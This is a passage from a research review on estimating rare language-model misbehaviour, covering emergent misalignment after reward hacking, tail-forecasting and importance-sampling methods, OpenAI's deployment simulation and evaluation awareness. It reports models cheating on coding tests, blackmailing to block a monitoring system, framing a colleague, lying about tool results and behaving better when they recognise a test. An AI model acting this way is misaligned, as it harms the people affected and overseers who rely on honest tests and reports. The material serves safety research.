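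Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect at Redwood Research with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. They then put it in situations where it could do serious harm. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the company introducing a system that monitors AI models. In another, it worked at a trading firm and could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

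Misbehaviour on these and other tests increased as the model began to cheat, and by the end of training it cheated nearly every time. Misbehaviour did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat. This is better evidence of a link between cheating and other misbehaviour than a correlation across models, because all the runs began with the same model.

The link depended on how the training presented the cheating. When the instructions said cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its scores for serious misbehaviour stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. Two models can therefore both habitually cheat in coding tests but behave very differently elsewhere. Mischel and Shoda's point about what a situation means to a person seems to apply to models too, since a count of cheating incidents leaves out whether the model learned to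 treat cheating as permitted.

A model's stated views do not reliably predict its behaviour either. Jose and Stastny also trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards, the models expressed this view when asked directly and defended it in debate. Yet once they learned to cheat, their overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents or the permission. Anyone relying on the models' stated views would have expected the documents to lower the scores. The documents had caused some misbehaviour before the models learned to cheat, which may explain part of the difference.

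In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found a weaker link when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's result at the UK AI Security Institute, using four openly available models. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described how, but serious misbehaviour followed only in some runs and mainly on two of the six tests. In one of the worst runs, Olmo 32B framed the colleague in 27% of trials, while its average across all six tests was 6.4%. GPT-OSS-120B barely changed. Unlike Jose and Stastny, they found no measurable benefit from telling the models that cheating was acceptable.

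*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-OSS-20B learned to cheat when trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, even after character training, which aims to instil lasting values or rules. If a single trait governed both mild and severe misbehaviour, the character training should have made the models less likely to cheat. A good score for general character, measured before the coding training, would have been a poor guide to what the models did after it.

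## Forecasting rare model behaviour from small tests

A developer can try to estimate the probability of a rare act directly, rather than infer it from the model's character. Ordinary scoring discards most of the evidence for this. A model that refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests scores 100%, whether every refusal was nearly certain or some of the requests came close to succeeding. Researchers have found two ways to recover some of this evidence. One measures how close the riskiest prompts came to succeeding and extrapolates to the much larger number of prompts the model will receive in use. The other, importance sampling, estimates how often one particular prompt produces a rare answer by studying a version of the model that gives such answers more often.

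Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem in roughly its present form in 2024, in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. They were interested in high-stakes settings but began with a much simpler task. They fed random strings of text to very small language models and tried to estimate how often a particular word fragment would be the most probable next one. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so simple counting would nearly always have given zero. ARC acknowledges that a developer worried about a single word could block it with a filter, and that the behaviour people fear involves long texts or sequences of actions.

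### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, moved from random strings to requests that people might actually make. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, p. A single answer is either harmful or not, but p can take any value from 0 to 1, so it shows how close a prompt came even when every sampled answer was harmless. The method has four steps:

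1. Measure p for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score belongs to roughly a 1-in-1,000 prompt and the tenth-highest to a 1-in-100 prompt.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

If the line holds, −log p for a 1-in-n prompt follows a power law, with c and b coming from the fitted line:

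−log p = c × n^(−b)

Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a p of 0.0001 and the riskiest has a p of 0.001. (The real method uses ten points, but two are enough for an example.) In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so each tenfold increase in a prompt's rarity multiplies −log p by 3/4.

| Rarity of the prompt | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 |
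| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.27 | 0.05 |

The developer has seen no prompt that works more than once in 1,000 tries, but should expect 100,000 prompts to include one that works about once in 50 tries. If p kept rising tenfold, it would reach 0.1 at 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 10 at 1 in 10 million. The double logarithm prevents this by keeping p below 1.

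The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values tends to follow one of three distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to follow the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the training of language models, where error also falls as a power law. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the line depends mainly on whether its forecasts come true.

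### How well the forecasts did

To test them, the team had another model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of this work, p was the probability that the tested model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. Researchers can calculate that from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without sampling any answers.

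For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, using the mean and standard deviation, and took the forecast from its extreme end. They call this the log-normal method and describe it as "extrapolating from average behavior". The comparison is therefore a fairly direct test of whether an average over many prompts can predict the worst one. The table shows their average errors as multiples, converted from the logarithmic scale they used.

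| | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the highest p, harmful requests | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Forecasts of the highest p that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in behaviour frequency, harmful requests | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Error in behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

A minority of very bad misses accounts for much of the 50-fold average error. When the team used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

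The direction of the errors matters as well as their size, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. An unbiased method would produce forecasts that are too low half the time. The fit to the ten highest scores did so less often than that, and the log-normal fit did so more often.

The gap was widest for behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose p exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The team forecast this frequency only when no test prompt had crossed the threshold. Errors in frequency can be much larger than errors in p because p rises slowly along the tail. In the worked example, a 1-in-100,000 prompt has only about four times the p of a 1-in-10,000 prompt, so a fourfold error in p becomes a tenfold error in frequency.

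The log-normal method's average error rose from about 2,000-fold with 100 test prompts to about 11,000-fold with 1,000, while the other method's error fell slightly. Part of the rise may reflect harder cases, because a behaviour absent from 1,000 prompts is usually rarer than one absent from 100. But we would also expect a rise if the method relies on the wrong statistics. A larger test measures the mean and standard deviation more precisely, just as Epstein's longer diaries did, but both mostly describe typical prompts.

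The forecasts of misaligned choices used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying important information to outside computers. The prompts that varied were standing instructions that made the model an assistant for some job, such as sales or medicine, and p was the probability that it chose the misaligned option. The average error in forecasting the highest p was 0.05 using the ten highest scores and 0.12 using the log-normal fit. In the cases that would matter most to a developer, where no test prompt had a p above 0.5, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the first method's advantage was smaller. When the team combined ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does on open-ended prompts.

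Using one fixed sentence to represent a harmful answer is another simplification, since a model could word the same information in many ways. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counting any answer that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 0.5. This test is more realistic, but an answer can contain a key term without being useful.

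### When the tail is not smooth

In all these experiments, the test prompts came from the same source as the forecast prompts, and the forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests. A developer expecting billions of prompts would have to extend the line much further. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use, but they accept that people may start using a model in new ways and that attackers may adapt to whatever works. They did not compare any forecast with real use, though OpenAI has since done so for less rare misbehaviour.

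In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a test of 250 prompts gave a forecast about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050, although it extrapolated only to prompts about eight times rarer than those in the test.

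Their analysis also helps explain why the forecasts in the earlier study were more often too high than too low. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 prompts as a 1-in-1,000 prompt, but on a logarithmic scale that prompt is on average as extreme as a 1-in-1,800 prompt. The positions of the other nine prompts are off by less, so the line climbs too steeply. This bias differs between models only in scale, and a different convention for placing the points can remove it.

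Other errors depend on the model. The tail may curve, so that scores rise faster or more slowly than the line. The test may also miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model had to keep a password secret. Most of the attempts to extract it followed ordinary templates, but 0.32% used strings of characters that an automated search had optimised to defeat the model. A test of 44 attempts usually contained none of these strings, so the line from it could describe only the ordinary attempts. A set of 891 usually contained at least one.

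Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common prompts can succeed, and fitting a better line would not help. The same problem arose with the man who was violent only after a particular humiliation, because his behaviour on ordinary days did not predict the violence.

Their remedy was to change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large remainder, forecast the remainder from the test, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, or the typical error about eightfold, and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model cut the squared error about threefold and improved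 the forecast for 33 of 40 sets.

Training a model against a risk measure can make the measure less trustworthy. A model that learns not to begin its reply with the password might reveal it later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, 388 of the replies leaked the password, and afterwards none did. This suggests that the model did not learn this shortcut, but the training can only smooth out the kinds of prompt the developer thought to include. They tested new passwords and new sets of prompts, but only of the kinds used in training.

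### Importance sampling for one prompt

Extrapolation needs a value of p for each test prompt, and measuring a small p by sampling is expensive. If p is 0.0001, estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about a million answers. Angell and colleagues reduce this cost by sampling from a less safe version of the model. They then correct for the fact that this version gives harmful answers too often, by weighting each answer according to how probable it was under the original model:

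p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over k sampled answers

Here h(x) is 1 if the answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and Q(x) is the probability that the less safe version does. Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a request, and there are two less safe versions of it.

| Answer | Original model | Well-matched version | Badly matched version |
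|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answer A | 0.002% | 10% | 49.9% |
| Harmful answer B | 0.008% | 40% | 0.1% |

The true p is 0.0001. With the well-matched version, about 50 of 100 sampled answers will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0002, whichever of the two harmful answers it is, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or 0.0001. These 100 samples give as precise an estimate as a million samples from the original model.

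The badly matched version gives harmful answers just as often, but they are nearly always A. About 90% of the time, 100 samples will include no B, and the estimate will be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. If one B appears, its weight of 0.08 raises the estimate to about 0.0008, eight times the true value. The method is still unbiased, meaning that the average over many repetitions would be exactly right, but almost any single estimate is badly wrong.

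Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, treat such missed routes to a harmful answer as a central difficulty of the approach. The less safe version has to fail in all the important ways the original model might, and in roughly the right proportions. Real answers are also many words long, so a small mismatch between the two versions at each word multiplies into a large one over the whole answer.

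Angell and colleagues make their less safe versions by steering, or altering a model's internal activity as it writes. They compare the activity that harmful and harmless requests produce, find the direction in which the two differ, and partly remove it, which weakens the model's tendency to refuse. To keep the match close, they can blend the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few words. An automatic search chooses the settings. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 0.0001. The reduction is much smaller than in the three-answer example because no steered model matches as closely.

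The team checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, so they could not confirm values far below 1 in 10,000. They also used the method to estimate how often a model would flatter the user or invent facts when asked harmless but leading questions. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling with the same number of samples, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviours.

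Estimates that took less computation made it practical to study how much the wording of a request matters. The team had a model write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one hateful request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. Some of that gap could be noise, because the comparison picks the highest of 25 estimates, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers sooner. A forecast that assumes prompts arrive at random does not account for an attacker who tries several wordings and keeps the one that works best.

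Angell and colleagues also combined their estimates with extreme value theory. Using 30% of the paraphrases, they accurately predicted the chance that the other 70% would include a prompt above a given level of risk. This was an easy test, however, because they were predicting for only a little over twice as many prompts as they had sampled, and a random split would put paraphrases of nearly every request in both groups.

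The method also depends heavily on the automatic judge. In the three-answer example, a refusal has a weight of about 2, because the original model refuses twice as often as the less safe version. If the judge mistakes one refusal in 100 samples for a harmful answer, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50. It is harder to notice when the judge misses a harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge does not recognise.

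### Cheaper estimates of rarer answers

Several groups have tried to reduce the required sampling further. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri start with Qwen 3 4B and a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and they blend the two models' scores for each next word in varying proportions. When the blend is mostly the unsafe copy, harmful answers are common, so their rate can be measured with few rollouts (sampled runs of the model). As the share of the original model rises, the logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to estimate the original model's rate.

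For example, if blends containing 70%, 80% and 90% of the original model gave harmful answers at rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, extending the line would give a predicted rate of 0.01% for the original. The calculation doesn't use the probability of any particular answer, so it avoids the unstable weights of importance sampling. But it assumes that the trend continues beyond the measured blends, and Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is only an observed pattern, which may not hold in other settings.

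Their headline figure of 30 times fewer rollouts measures how efficiently the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates such a rate. They took requests that the model had refused in all of 100 tries and tested how well each method could tell which ones would succeed at least once in 100,000. They scored the methods by the area under the curve, which, as with the suicide algorithms, reflects only ranking, so a method could score well and still put every probability ten times too low. Their method also beat importance sampling, but only a plain form that sampled directly from the unsafe copy. Angell and colleagues had found that tuning the less safe version made their own estimates considerably more reliable.

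Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events. Their method trains the less safe version by adjusting the model's own parameters, while penalising changes that would make the weights unstable. Unlike steering, it needs no examples of the rare behaviour to start from. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. The events were simple, such as whether particular word fragments appeared in the output, because the team needed to be able to establish their true probabilities. The two models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The result shows that such small probabilities can be estimated, but not yet that the method works for harmful behaviour in a large model.

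Even in these favourable conditions, the estimates were rough. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, estimates from 128 samples of the trained version were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That could still be good enough for some decisions. A developer who can tolerate one failure in a million uses does not need to know whether the true rate is one in 100 million or one in a billion.

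Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using a less safe version. They pause at intervals to check its unfinished answers, copy those that seem to be heading towards the rare event, drop some of the others, and adjust each answer's weight in the estimate to compensate. For instance, if five of 100 equally weighted answers look promising, their combined weight is 5%. The researchers might turn them into 50 copies that share the same 5%, which lets them sample ten times as many continuations of those answers without distorting the final estimate.

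Poor guesses about which answers look promising waste effort but don't bias the estimate. Liu and colleagues take their guesses from the model's internal activity, so they still need access to the model itself. They can reuse the same samples if they later change the definition of the event, whereas a less safe version of the model designed for the old definition might miss much of what the new one covers.

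### Searching for rare prompts

The methods for single prompts give little information about how often dangerous prompts occur. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that a small subset of inputs causes most of a model's failures, so they concentrated their sampling on those inputs. They also found that models with indistinguishable scores on standard tests had substantially different failure rates. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 answers per request. A developer who chose between two models by their average scores could easily pick the one more prone to rare failures.

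RARETRAP, a method by Eshra and colleagues, estimates how common such inputs are without access to a model's inner workings. It replaces one very rare event with a chain of less rare ones. The researchers send the model 1,000 random prompts and keep the 10% with the most extreme answers. They make small changes to those prompts, keeping only the new versions whose answers still meet the cutoff for that 10%, until they have 1,000 prompts again. Then they keep the most extreme 10% of the new group and repeat the process.

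One test looked for answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that ran to at least 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, with 10% of prompts passing each time. In the last group, 33.5% of the prompts reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Sending the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

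RARETRAP's prompts are random strings of 40 fragments from another model's vocabulary, and they look little like what people normally type. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. When Eshra and colleagues changed the source of the vocabulary, the estimated rate of over-long answers from one Nvidia model fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. They did not find that either source always gave higher estimates, so a developer could not choose one as the cautious option.

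The chain also works only if the behaviour comes in degrees. An answer of 8,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000, but many catastrophic acts have no obvious halfway point. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose combined commands delete important data. A score that records only whether the data was deleted can't guide a search towards that outcome. Researchers would have to find some other sign that a run was getting closer, much as Mischel and Shoda hoped to see a mild version of a severe reaction.

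Some rare acts may be impossible to find by sampling. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly work out the input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but estimating that code's probability is easy because all codes are about equally likely. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test could pose a similar problem, since testers might never find a prompt that it treats as real use.

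For such cases, ARC proposes fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and calculating how often that activity would lead to the rare output. This method doesn't require finding a prompt that produces the output. In ARC's experiments, it did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling. The comparison relied on first adjusting every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer testing a real model would not know.

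Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling over prompts often found no example of the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. ARC's method based on internal activity avoided zeros but tended to give estimates that were too high. Their new method, which searches through patterns of internal activity in stages, was less biased and often did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, ARC's method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest that auditors looking for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates, while a team that can investigate only a few alarms may prefer the less biased one.

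## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour

OpenAI published its comparison of forecasts with real use in June 2026, as part of Deployment Simulation, a method that uses people's conversations with one model to forecast how often the next one will misbehave. The method, as described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, has five steps:

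1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Write a fixed grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, have another model grade the replies, and record the resulting rates as forecasts.
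5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Each forecast estimates p, the failure rate from the first section, using prompts close to those the model will receive in use. It covers only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who do not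 let OpenAI train on their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the new forecasts.

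### Forecasting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of prompts from real use that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses this test when deciding whether to launch a model.

Across three releases, the real rate of some harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%). The Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%), all of which the simulation also predicted correctly.

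Three of those five cases concern extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the challenging extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. In real use, the rate rose 18-fold with GPT-5.1, fell by more than half with GPT-5.2 and rose almost sixfold with GPT-5.4. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. When smaller changes are included as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation still looks better, but by less than in the headline figures.

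### Forecasting the rate

A developer also needs to know how common each kind of misbehaviour will be. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
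| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The best result in the table is for lying about tools, which covers misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. Its rate tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, the forecast and actual rates correlated .91 on a logarithmic scale.

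The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 17 cases per million replies, and the actual rate was 352, about 21 times as high. The forecast also implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's.

The simulation also failed to beat a baseline that assumes each rate will be the same as it was with the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = .66 in a test of whether it was better). The scoring rule gives a lot of weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories largely decided the result. Compared with the baseline, the simulation did best on lying about tools and worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

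Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those categories. The simulation was more accurate in only three of the nine more stable categories, and a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which categories will change.

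The statistical advantage over the Challenging Prompts is also fragile. It was not significant with the forecasts that the team registered before the release (p = .13). It was significant with the second set (p = .006), but the team then corrected a mistake in its calculation of the rival forecasts, which raised the p-value to .047. Because the team made this correction after seeing the outcomes, it does not treat the final result as confirmation. It deserves credit for publishing all three results, since few readers could otherwise have discovered how much they varied.

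### Why the correlation was high anyway

The correlation of .91 is compatible with these failures because it mostly reflects differences in how common the categories are. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it mentioned being in an evaluation, whereas the rate for a typical category changed only about 1.5-fold from one model to the next. Any forecast that predicts high rates for common kinds of misbehaviour and low rates for rare kinds will therefore correlate strongly with the actual rates.

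We can check this using the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 categories. On a logarithmic scale, the actual rates correlate .88 with the forecasts and .87 with GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is also about 1.5-fold for both, so using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts would have been about as accurate, without any simulation.

One very bad forecast also lowers the correlation only slightly. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, but leaving out that category would raise the correlation only from .88 to .95. An error shared by every category, such as forecasts that were all ten times too low, would not lower it at all.

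The actual rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, the weekly rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. A model's overall rate is an average over weeks, so even a perfect forecast of it could be far from the rate in any given week.

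### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people start having different conversations, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model is deployed. To separate these two sources of error, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between the new replies and the originals had to come from the simulation.

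Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With perfectly realistic conditions, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helped.

Tools are harder to simulate because an agent may make hundreds of calls to outside systems, and each result affects what it does next. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and records of earlier responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another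 model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the simulator had all the extra information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes forecasts made from internal coding sessions, so the method is now part of how the company assesses new models.

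Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. Predictions based on WildChat were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the WildChat errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the rest.

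Sheahan and Carroll also found a possible link between ordinary and severe misbehaviour. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios to look for high-stakes failings such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two rankings correlated .97. Everyday lapses and severe acts may have a common source, in which case a developer could learn about severe acts by counting everyday lapses. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday lapses too. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. A ranking based on overall scores cannot settle the question, because a severe act that almost never happens adds almost nothing to either score. Petrova and Burden's common factor had the same limitation.

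### Tests that models can recognise

Another advantage of real conversations over invented tests is that they do not look like tests. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone was overseeing or grading it.

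| | Real use | Simulated use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The first row shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and the other two show whether it brings up the subject unprompted. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every coding or mathematics test, often from its format, but its reasoning in those tests never mentioned being tested for alignment. In tests designed to detect scheming, its reasoning mentioned this 27% of the time. It also classed 5% of real conversations as tests, mostly ones in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

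Recognition can bias an average badly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it takes them for real use and in 0.1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the two averages are

tests: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.11%

real use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.96%

The test result is almost nine times too low. Running more tests would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure, because the model's recognising that it is being tested skews nearly every result in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel out.

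The effect on a rare and severe act could be larger still. If a model never commits the act when it recognises a test, only the 1% of tests that it fails to recognise provide evidence. If the act never occurs in 10,000 tests, only 100 of them count as evidence, so the upper limit from the rule of three rises from 0.03% to 3%.

The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models and found that all six did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. The tests measured how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved or worsened its behaviour, depending on whether the description was correct. For instance,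 an agent that thinks it is being tested for persistence might push past a warning it would otherwise obey.

Believing that a situation isn't real can also make harmful acts more likely. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an Anthropic model that tried to attack real people's software during a test of its hacking ability. In reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that testers count such acts as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

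Models also differ in how much they respond to signs of a test, so recognising a test can distort comparisons between them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task in which models had often cheated and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The older model cheated about 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the line, and about 7.6 times as often with it. peralice calls this quick experiment on a single task very tentative, but the change in Fable 5.2 is large.

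Developers often report how common evaluation awareness is without reporting how it changes behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic found internal signs that recognition of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the average for the effect.

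### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

Tests have become harder to interpret since GPT-5.2. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a review of the properties that let people oversee a model, such as whether it writes its reasoning down. The review concludes that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

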